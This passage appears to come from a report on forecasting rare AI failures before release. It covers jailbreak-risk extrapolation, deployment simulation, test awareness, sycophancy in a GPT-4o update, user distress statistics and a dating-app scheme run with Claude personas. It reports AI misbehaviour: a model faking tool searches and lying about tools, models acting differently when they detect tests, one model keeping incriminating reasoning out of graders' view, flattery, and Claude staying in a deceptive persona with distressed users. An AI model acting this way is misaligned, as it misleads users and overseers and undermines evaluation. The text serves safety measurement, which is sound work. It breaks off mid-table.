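The basic quantity is the elicitation probability, the chance that a given question, asked once, produces a particular behaviour. A question that gets a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries has an elicitation probability of 0.0001, and a tester who asks it once will almost certainly see a refusal. When a model faces many questions, most of the danger often comes from the few with the highest elicitation probabilities. Forecasters therefore need to estimate how high those probabilities will go.

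Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of about −2.6, 1% has a score of −1.5 and 50% has a score of 0.4. The conversion is useful because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern called the Gumbel distribution. If S(ψ) is the share of questions that score above ψ, then at the high end its logarithm falls along a straight line:

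ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Setting S to 1/*n* gives the score that only one question in *n* exceeds, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a. Because this score depends on ln *n* and *a* is negative, every tenfold increase in the number of questions raises the top score by the same amount. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set by ordinary least squares, extend it to the number of questions they expect after launch, and convert the resulting score back into a probability.

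Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 questions. One in a hundred scores above −2.0, an elicitation probability of 0.06%, and one in a thousand scores above −1.5, a probability of 1.1%. The score therefore rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase in rarity. Extending this pattern gives a score of −0.5 for the worst question in 100,000, a probability of 19%. Although no question in the test worked more than about once in ninety tries, the developer should expect someone to find one after launch that works about one time in five.

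The developer can also use the same line to estimate how many questions will have more than a given chance, such as 50%, of producing a harmful answer, and how likely it is that at least one answer will be harmful if each question is asked once. The second probability is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which is the earlier formula with a different probability for each use. It can be high even when no single question is very likely to produce a harmful answer.

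To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training write 100,000 questions on each. They put the questions to two Claude models and to the base models from which Anthropic had trained them. They split the questions into small test sets and large sets that stood in for deployment. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling any answers.

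When the researchers used 900 questions to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the question-set sizes they tried, 72% did. They compared the straight-line method with a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores, so it extrapolates from ordinary questions as well as extreme ones. The baseline underestimated the worst-question risk 72% of the time, while the straight-line method did so 34% of the time. Developers should prefer to err towards overestimates, since an underestimate makes a launch look safer than it is.

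Coming within a factor of ten is a generous target, and some forecasts missed it by a lot. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. Most of this error probably involves probabilities so small that it hardly matters in practice, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The line is also fitted to only ten points, so an unlucky test set can change its slope a lot.

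Measuring one fixed sentence misses every other way of giving the same dangerous information. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 questions per topic, Jones and colleagues sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telling keyword. The forecasts remained accurate, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude for the worst question. They also tested the method without an attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that turn a model into, say, a sales or medical assistant, and forecast how likely the model would be to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under the worst prompt. The average error was 0.05, against 0.12 for the baseline, though choosing between two answers is very different from taking an action.

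The main weakness is that the test questions and the "deployment" questions came from the same pool, so Jones and colleagues studied what happens when the number of questions grows and nothing else changes. Unlike real attackers, their simulated adversaries never responded to a refusal by trying something different. The results therefore support forecasts about a large crowd asking the same sorts of question as the test crowd, but are of little use for forecasting what a small group could do by working out new ones. The experiments also did not go beyond 500,000 questions. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue into the billions, which is plausible, but checking it would require billions of queries.

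### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer that already has a model in use can get realistic questions from that model's users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), published in June, announced a method built on this idea, called Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe its five steps:

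1. Take a random sample of recent messages to the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and discard everything after it.
2. Have the new, unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, settle on a fixed grading prompt, have a grader model apply it, and count the bad replies. The resulting rate is the forecast.
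5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Developers seldom do anything like step five, and it is the best thing about the method, because it shows them how wrong they were.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tools, in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They made their forecasts for the earlier launches in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, improved the method after it, and registered new forecasts the day before looking at the outcomes. The new forecasts were blind, though not strictly made before launch.

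OpenAI reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set in launch decisions. Over three launches, some category of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

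Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts involved extremist content. Every model had a 0.0% failure rate on those prompts, so the benchmark showed no change at any launch. In real use, the rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies, fell to 0.8 and then rose to 4.6. As the rule of three implies, a developer that sees zero failures in a modest test can't tell whether a rare behaviour has become several times more common.

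Deployment Simulation does less well against a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score across all 20 was no better. It won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less.

Williams and colleagues reasonably argue that the big changes are the ones that matter. But nobody knows before launch which categories will change, so a developer can only look for large changes in the forecast, and some of those are mistakes. The worst example is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. GPT-5.2 did this 11 times per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall to 1.7 for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about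 21 times the forecast. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of three. The simulation also predicted that lying about tools would rise from 65 to 198 per 100,000. That forecast would have looked equally striking before launch, but it was close to the real rate of 207.

Williams and colleagues found a likely cause for the worst errors. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the rates still differed from those in real use, so the simulated environment must have been wrong. They suspect a mismatch between the software that generated the test replies and the software behind ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Without this kind of problem, the largest prediction error would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, but the fix still needs to be tested on another launch.

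Calculator hacking was also the method's best result in the search for unknown problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before that release. This is a single retrospective success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

### What the simulation leaves out

OpenAI estimates that its experiments can detect behaviours that occur at least once in about 200,000 messages. A behaviour just below that rate would still occur nearly 500 times a day at 100 million messages a day. Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more examples than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real conversations after launch to support the claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, but they could still rule out only behaviours more common than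 roughly one in 35,000. A simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including even one case of a failure that happens once in ten million.

Williams and colleagues also excluded from their sample users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data to improve models, Temporary Chats, business accounts, OpenAI's own employees, API traffic, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file. These exclusions help protect privacy but make the sample less useful for threat modeling, because a fraudster who wants to send thousands of requests will probably use the API, and a careful one will switch off data sharing. The forecasts are therefore best read as covering everyday chats by ordinary users.

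Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and websites that keep changing. The developer also can't test an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge model then had to pick the real run from a pair. Without these resources, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

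OpenAI ran a simulation of this kind before releasing GPT-6 Astra, replaying more than 54,000 of its employees' Codex tasks. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers work differently. The graders judged misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so some of the drop could reflect misbehaviour that the graders missed. This is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better in tests of its actions.

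People outside the company can't replay its private conversations, but they can use public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. On average, their forecasts of how often misbehaviour occurs came within roughly a factor of three of the real rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. An outside auditor could therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly how often a chatbot misbehaves, but should not rely on it for agents.

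### When a model recognises a test

The rule of three assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the developer can collect thousands of test results without a failure that are weak evidence of how it will behave for users.

Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in three ways. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test or real use. They also had monitors check GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). Finally, they had monitors check that reasoning for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will oversee or judge its work.

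| Where the conversation came from | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Scheming here means covertly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

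The left-hand column shows that GPT-5.2 can spot a test when asked, not that it was thinking about tests while it worked. The clues are often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The written reasoning is better evidence of what the model was thinking about, but it probably gives an underestimate, since a model may not write down everything that affects its answer. The 26.8% also comes largely from one test about sabotaging safety evaluations, which supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples and had a rate of 44%. In most of the other scheming tests, the rate was below 5%.

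Some real conversations also raise the suspicion that they are tests. Many of the 5.38% came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with school assignments, both of which look like tests.

The replayed conversations closely resemble real ones on all three measures, which may be the strongest argument for Deployment Simulation. But in this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 itself had started. Before a real launch, the earlier replies in a long conversation come from an older model, and a capable new model might detect that it did not write them. Williams and colleagues did not test for that clue here.

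### Measuring the far tail

To measure rates well below one in 200,000, a developer needs some way to make failures more common during the test and then correct for having done so. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling, an old statistical technique. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which pushes it towards harmful answers. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it:

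weight = P(answer from the original model) ÷ P(answer from the unsafe version)

Suppose the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer once in ten tries and the original gives it once in 100,000. Each appearance then counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the answer turns up 50 times in 500 samples, the estimate is 50 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 500, or one in 100,000, which matches the original's true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. The reduction in samples was smaller in the actual experiments, where the estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

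Angell and colleagues used an efficient measurement method to test how much a question's wording affects the risk of a harmful answer. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to trick the model being tested. Phi-4 gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia about once in a million tries, but the estimated rate for one rewritten version was 19%. A developer that measures a single wording very precisely may therefore learn almost nothing about the risk from the topic.

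This makes Jones and colleagues' forecasting method more useful, since it deals with whole collections of questions, and importance sampling can supply the elicitation probabilities it needs without relying on one fixed sentence. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise treats forecasting and direct estimation as complementary, because forecasting shows when failures may emerge at scale and direct estimation gives a precise figure for one rare event. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their reworded questions to predict the worst among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But extrapolating to a set little more than twice as large is far easier than extrapolating from 900 questions to 90,000.

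This kind of importance sampling requires the model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open-weight models. But the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) requires only sending prompts and reading replies. The paper studies two expensive malfunctions, writing at enormous length and repeating the same phrases.

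RareTrap starts from random numbers and uses a small helper model to turn them into prompts 40 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the model under test and keeps the 100 that produce the longest replies. It then makes small random changes to those 100 to produce 900 new prompts, accepting only changes that keep the reply above the current length cut-off, and again keeps the top tenth. Each round selects replies ten times rarer than the last. If it takes three rounds of selection and a third of the last group passes the target length, the probability of a reply that long is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about one in 3,000.

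That is roughly the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, with a target of 20,000 tokens. Eshra and colleagues needed 3,700 prompts to get it. With the same number of purely random prompts, the expected count *Np* would have been about 1.2, far too few cases to study. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, exceeded the target about once in 76 prompts. In nearly all of those cases, it used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no visible text.

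As Eshra and colleagues say, these figures do not forecast how often users will run into the problem. The prompts are close to random strings that few people would type. Changing the helper model shifted some estimates by up to a hundredfold because it changed the mix of prompts. The figures are still useful for comparing models on the same prompts and for collecting examples of a failure so that the developer can fix it. Eshra and colleagues checked their estimates against ordinary sampling in only four configurations, and they do not claim accuracy for much rarer events. Work on safety failures has mostly used small models so far. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (October 2026) tests a newer technique on a tiny story-writing model and two open-weight models with seven and eight billion parameters.

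### Which failures a developer can forecast

Before launch, a developer can now forecast the rates of many known kinds of misbehaviour in everyday chat, provided they occur more often than about once in 200,000 messages and the developer has recent conversations to replay. These forecasts are typically right within a factor of about two, but occasionally badly wrong. For rarer failures on a topic it has already identified, the developer can extrapolate from the worst test questions to roughly estimate the risk at a hundred times the volume. That estimate is accurate enough to decide whether a risk deserves more work, but not to promise that a failure will happen less than once a year.

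These forecasts get much worse when the launch changes what people ask. A new model that can book travel or run a laboratory robot will receive requests that no earlier conversation contains, and attackers will change their methods once they meet its safeguards. Replaying more old conversations would not help with either problem. Developers also can't forecast a failure that is both very rare and of a kind nobody has thought of, because they don't know where to concentrate their tests.

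Testers are much more likely to find a rare failure if they know where to look. Suppose that one Inkwell edit in a thousand shortens medical instructions containing a "not", and that Inkwell wrongly drops the "not" only in those edits. The failure rate among them is then one in 2,000. If the company had run all 10,000 tests on edits of this kind, instead of spreading them over every kind of edit, it could have expected five failures and would have had a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one. The company found the failure through heavy use, but it could have found it before launch if someone had asked which single missing word would do the most harm.

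## Harms that no single exchange shows

A careful reader can spot a missing "not" by checking the edit that contains it, but other harms leave no such mistake to find. Suppose a man asks Inkwell every evening to improve a message to his brother, explaining each time that his brother is being unreasonable. Each time, Inkwell sympathises and sharpens a phrase. After six weeks and forty messages, the brothers have stopped speaking, but anyone who grades just one of these exchanges will see a polite assistant doing what its user asked.

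Aggregate harm of this kind is visible only across many exchanges, users or weeks. A developer that grades answers one at a time can't find it by grading more of them, because each answer is acceptable on its own. The developer has to examine a larger unit, such as one person's history over several weeks or all the accounts one customer controls. Even Deployment Simulation, which replays real conversations, has the new model write only the next reply, so it could measure how readily Inkwell takes the man's side but not how that affects his family.

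### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them at the expense of the truth. It praised poor ideas, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a candid account of how the update came to be released.

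OpenAI put each update through several checks. It ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Staff who knew how the model was supposed to behave spent time talking to it, which they called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user and the model's answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in real use, and looked at their ratings, preferences and habits.

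Checks built around malicious users had a gap here, because nobody was attacking anything. The problem came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by having it write answers, scoring them with several reward signals and making the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. If *w* is the weight on the new signal, a simplified version of the total is:

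total reward = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user rating

Suppose, with invented scores, that a frank answer about a bad business plan gets 8 from the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. With no weight on user ratings, the frank answer wins by 8 to 6. At a weight of 25%, it still wins, by 7 to 6.75. At 30%, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.8, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. In its early explanation, OpenAI similarly said it believed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

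The new version generally did well in offline evaluations, and people in the A/B test seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back to it every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. However, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. On either account, OpenAI knew about the testers' unease before the launch and chose to rely on the evaluation and A/B test results.

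| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late March | Released an earlier update, known internally as GG |
| Thursday, April 24 | Began rolling out the new update, known as HH |
| Friday, April 25 | Completed the rollout |
| Sunday, April 27 | Decided to withdraw HH and, late that night, changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback to GG, which took about 24 hours |
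| Friday, May 2 | Published its detailed explanation |

The rollback came quickly, after four days, but it did not solve the whole problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and those included GG. OpenAI still went back to GG to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Users had quickly noticed and mocked the most absurd flattery, but people harmed by milder flattery had much less reason to complain and may have enjoyed it.

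### What OpenAI could have found earlier

A developer can test for sycophancy one answer at a time, even though the harm from it can take weeks to build up. A tester might ask for an opinion on a poem twice, once presenting it as her own and once as a stranger's, and see whether the praise changes. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged the behaviour. OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance and mirroring, but the company had not made that work part of its launch process. OpenAI could therefore have found the flattery before launch, and its testers more or less did, but the company overruled them.

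OpenAI treated the A/B test result as evidence against the testers' concern, but it was hardly evidence either way. People tend to like flattery, so the new version would probably have scored well whether it was more helpful or merely more flattering. In the company's defence, a developer that blocked every update that somebody found slightly off would release very few.

Later research on another chatbot supports this criticism. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that an assistant will leave someone with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that do not reflect the person's own values. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. OpenAI did not have this result in April 2025, but researchers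 had reported in 2023 that training on human feedback can encourage sycophancy.

The effect on people over several weeks was much harder to establish before launch. In the autumn of 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use ChatGPT daily. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this may be partly because unhappy people use a chatbot more. The study led to a proposal to nudge people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some OpenAI employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not adopt the proposal until months later.

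The study was too small to detect rare, severe effects. OpenAI later estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a group of 981 people would include an average of 0.7 cases. A tester would need about 34,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate at the 5% significance level, even with a perfect method of recognising the signs.

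OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users, so a tiny fraction of them would have filled both test groups. But the company would have had to run the test for weeks and look for distress, and in April 2025 it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation.

OpenAI also says it had not seen people use ChatGPT as much for deeply personal advice even a year earlier. It had some warning. In 2020, many users of Replika, an app that ran on OpenAI's technology and let people create chatbot friends, became strongly attached to them. Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the underlying model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users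 "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

The trend was visible in public posts. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) analysed 137,154 posts from the largest ChatGPT forum on Reddit in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy, or about feeling attached to it, began to rise almost immediately after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. They then designed a monitor that checks posts day by day and raises an alert when a topic becomes substantially more common. Its statistical test keeps the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however long the monitor runs. When they ran it on the old posts in order, it detected the growth in emotional engagement by October 2024, six months before the sycophantic update.

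Reddit posters are not typical of ChatGPT's users. Dai and colleagues also designed their monitor with hindsight, while an analyst in 2024 would have had to decide which of many growing topics deserved attention. Still, OpenAI had far better data than public forum posts and did not need to wait for them to learn how people were using its product.

This evidence came from people already using GPT-4o, but it was available before OpenAI launched the April update. When a developer updates a product every few months, evidence from the current version belongs in the pre-launch assessment of the next one. OpenAI had a signal of the flattery and overruled it. It needed real users to learn how widespread emotional reliance had become, but it could have learned this months sooner. Only the effect of weeks of flattery on the most vulnerable people was nearly impossible to discover before release, partly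 because no responsible researcher would deliberately expose them to it.

### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates of how often such signs appear. The third column below applies them to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
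|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

All three problems look several times rarer when OpenAI counts messages instead of people. The counts are not exactly comparable, because the message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. A person in crisis may also send many ordinary messages, and a grader who samples messages at random will mostly see those.

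These figures describe people who showed signs of distress while using ChatGPT, not people whom ChatGPT harmed. Many would have been ill or suicidal without it. The weekly figures also don't show how long the signs last. If 1.2 million people show heightened attachment every week, they could be the same people for six months or a different group each time, and the first would be far more worrying. OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare conversations can change the numbers significantly.

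Sharma and colleagues found similarly low rates in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in 1,000 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. To protect privacy, the researchers analysed each conversation separately, so they could not tell whether someone returned the next day holding the same belief more firmly. They expect the effects of repeated instances to compound.

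A small share of messages can also matter a great deal to the people who send them. OpenAI researchers had reported that under 2% of ChatGPT messages concerned companionship or social and emotional issues. Yet Dai and colleagues found that emotional engagement played a part in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints (about 30%) on the Reddit forum after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025.

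Journalism provides the best evidence of how severe individual cases are. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. Because reporters look for serious cases, this count can't show how common such crises are, and it does not prove that the chatbot caused each one. The cases do show that some of the people counted in OpenAI's percentages were in serious danger.

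In October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds the allegations that OpenAI could have foreseen the harms and that it misled the public about whether its safety testing was adequate. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it will keep adding safeguards with the help of experts. The allegations may all concern events before August 2026, when the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for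 teenagers.

### Watching a conversation instead of an answer

After the April update, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as sycophancy as reasons to block a launch, even if its only evidence was its testers' judgement. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models. Evidence from use had become part of the next pre-launch assessment, as it should in continuous threat modeling.

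The company has also started to give the model some of the history that a single message leaves out. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that one model writes about earlier signs of serious danger for ChatGPT to consider in a later conversation. A question that looks harmless may mean something else if the same person talked about hurting someone the day before. In OpenAI's tests of risk across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many unsafe responses remain. The summaries cover only acute dangers, so none would be written about the man who is slowly falling out with his brother.

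Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to monitor problems that emerge slowly in the Microsoft study *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They argue that a company can observe what its model says but usually can't observe psychological harm directly, because the harm depends on the user's circumstances and may develop over many conversations. They therefore chose eight model behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm. In four of them, the model claims to have consciousness, a human life story, a body or emotions. In the others, it asks the user to stay for the model's sake, presents itself as better than human company, promises to agree whatever happens, or helps the user invade someone's privacy.

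The detector works in two stages. A simple classifier picks out replies that might contain one of the eight behaviours. A large language model then judges those replies, and the detector flags a behaviour only if both stages detect it. On replies that a person had labelled, 86% of its flags were correct and it caught 76% of the real instances, averaged over the eight behaviours. In a sample of ordinary conversations, the first stage cut the work for the expensive judge by 97%, which makes constant monitoring much more affordable.

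Akpinar and colleagues then applied the detector to 705 conversations from a study of people whose chats with AI models showed signs of delusion. It flagged 14.9% of the models' replies. When a reply contained one of the behaviours, the next reply was 3.6 to 7.3 times as likely as the average reply to contain it again, depending on the behaviour. The ratio was highest for the model asking the user to stay.

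This clustering is a good reason to look at whole conversations, but it doesn't show that the conversations were getting worse. If a model claimed to have emotions at a steady rate in one conversation out of four and never in the others, the next reply after such a claim would be four times as likely as the average reply to contain another, even without escalation. The researchers also had no information on what happened to the users. Until someone links these patterns to people's health over time, a company can use them to choose which kinds of conversation to investigate, but not to count how many people its model has harmed.

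### A dating network that looked like role-play

Aggregate harm can also be deliberate, unlike the harm from the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China (case GTG-15001) that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the apps as fully human. During two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and sent roughly 2.36 million messages.

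The studio mixed these personas with real people, at about three to one, in the feed of profiles that users swiped through. It paid the real people to do what Claude could not, such as make live video calls and follow users on social media, so that suspicious users would find somebody genuine. A smaller model from another company suggested replies for these workers to tap. Users had a limited allowance of messages and matches and paid for more with in-app coins, so the studio made money from keeping them talking. Its software also generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect they were talking to a bot.

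Little of this was visible in the text that Claude received. Each persona's system prompt read like that of an ordinary role-play or companion app. The personas sent about two messages a second in total, but this averaged no more than about seven a day per recipient. A grader who read one exchange would have seen two people flirting, or an AI companion flirting with a customer who had asked for one. The same messages are harmless if the customer knows that an AI is writing them.

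The prompts did contain some clues, because they told the personas never to reveal that they were automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. A strict filter could look for both instructions, but it would also catch games and companion apps whose users know they are talking to an AI and want it to stay in character. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning but stayed in persona, including when users disclosed a serious illness or acute distress.

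The operation looked different once investigators examined its accounts, network traffic and code, which showed measures that an honest companion app has no need for. The studio had bought access through Chinese resellers that rotate accounts to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions. It used many throwaway organisations as well as its employees' accounts, and sent its traffic through a proxy server in the United States. Investigators who linked these accounts could see one business running thousands of romantic personas. They also found developer documentation for an interface that appeared only while an app store was reviewing the app, and code that the studio had varied across more than 20 apps so that the stores would not connect them.

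Anthropic does not say which clue its investigators noticed first. Its general defences against account abuse often catch accounts on these reseller networks, so it could have banned some of the accounts without knowing they had anything to do with dating. Anthropic closed the accounts it had linked to the operation and told Apple, Google and the other AI companies what it had found.

Better grading of single answers would have helped much more with GPT-4o than with the dating network. Each sycophantic answer was slightly flawed, so a grader checking for sycophancy could have caught the problem before it affected anyone. A dating persona's answer could be good in itself, because the deception lay in what the studio had told its customers. ChatGPT's users also knew whose product they were using and could complain to OpenAI within hours. People on the dating apps did not know that Claude was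 involved, and a victim who discovered the deception would probably have complained to the app or the app store.

The remedies also differ. OpenAI could make ChatGPT less sycophantic by changing the model, and no opponent was trying to undo the change, although OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep people coming back. Anthropic could close the studio's accounts, but the studio still had its apps, its customers and a good reason to open new accounts. Randomly sampling conversations is a sensible way to look for a fault that one update has spread across millions of users, but it is a poor way to find a studio like this one, because every sampled message may look like ordinary role-play.

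Anthropic could have tested some of this before launch. It already knew of a 2025 case in which someone offered scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages, so a tester had good reason to play a lonely user who mentions a serious illness and sincerely asks whether anyone real is there. That test would have shown whether Claude stays in persona when it shouldn't, but it would not have revealed the studio, because Anthropic could examine the studio's accounts and customers only once the operation was running.

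## What social platforms learned from abuse after launch

When a company bans a network of accounts, the people behind it can open new accounts and change whatever gave them away. Social platforms have dealt with such opponents for much longer than AI companies. Social platforms have also apologised for several harms they called unforeseen, some of which they could have found with very little effort.

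### The cycle of attack and response

*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that protected Facebook from spammers, fraudsters and phishers. It checked everything users read or wrote on the site, running 25 billion checks a day. Spammers work hard to stop Facebook from learning what their spam looks like. This makes the problem harder than most machine learning, where the people who produce the data don't mind if a program learns from it. Someone shopping for shoes, for example, is happy for a search engine to learn their taste.

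Stein and colleagues divide the contest into four phases, which repeat for as long as the attacker finds it worthwhile:

| Phase | What is happening | Who has the upper hand | What Facebook tries to do |
|---|---|---|---|
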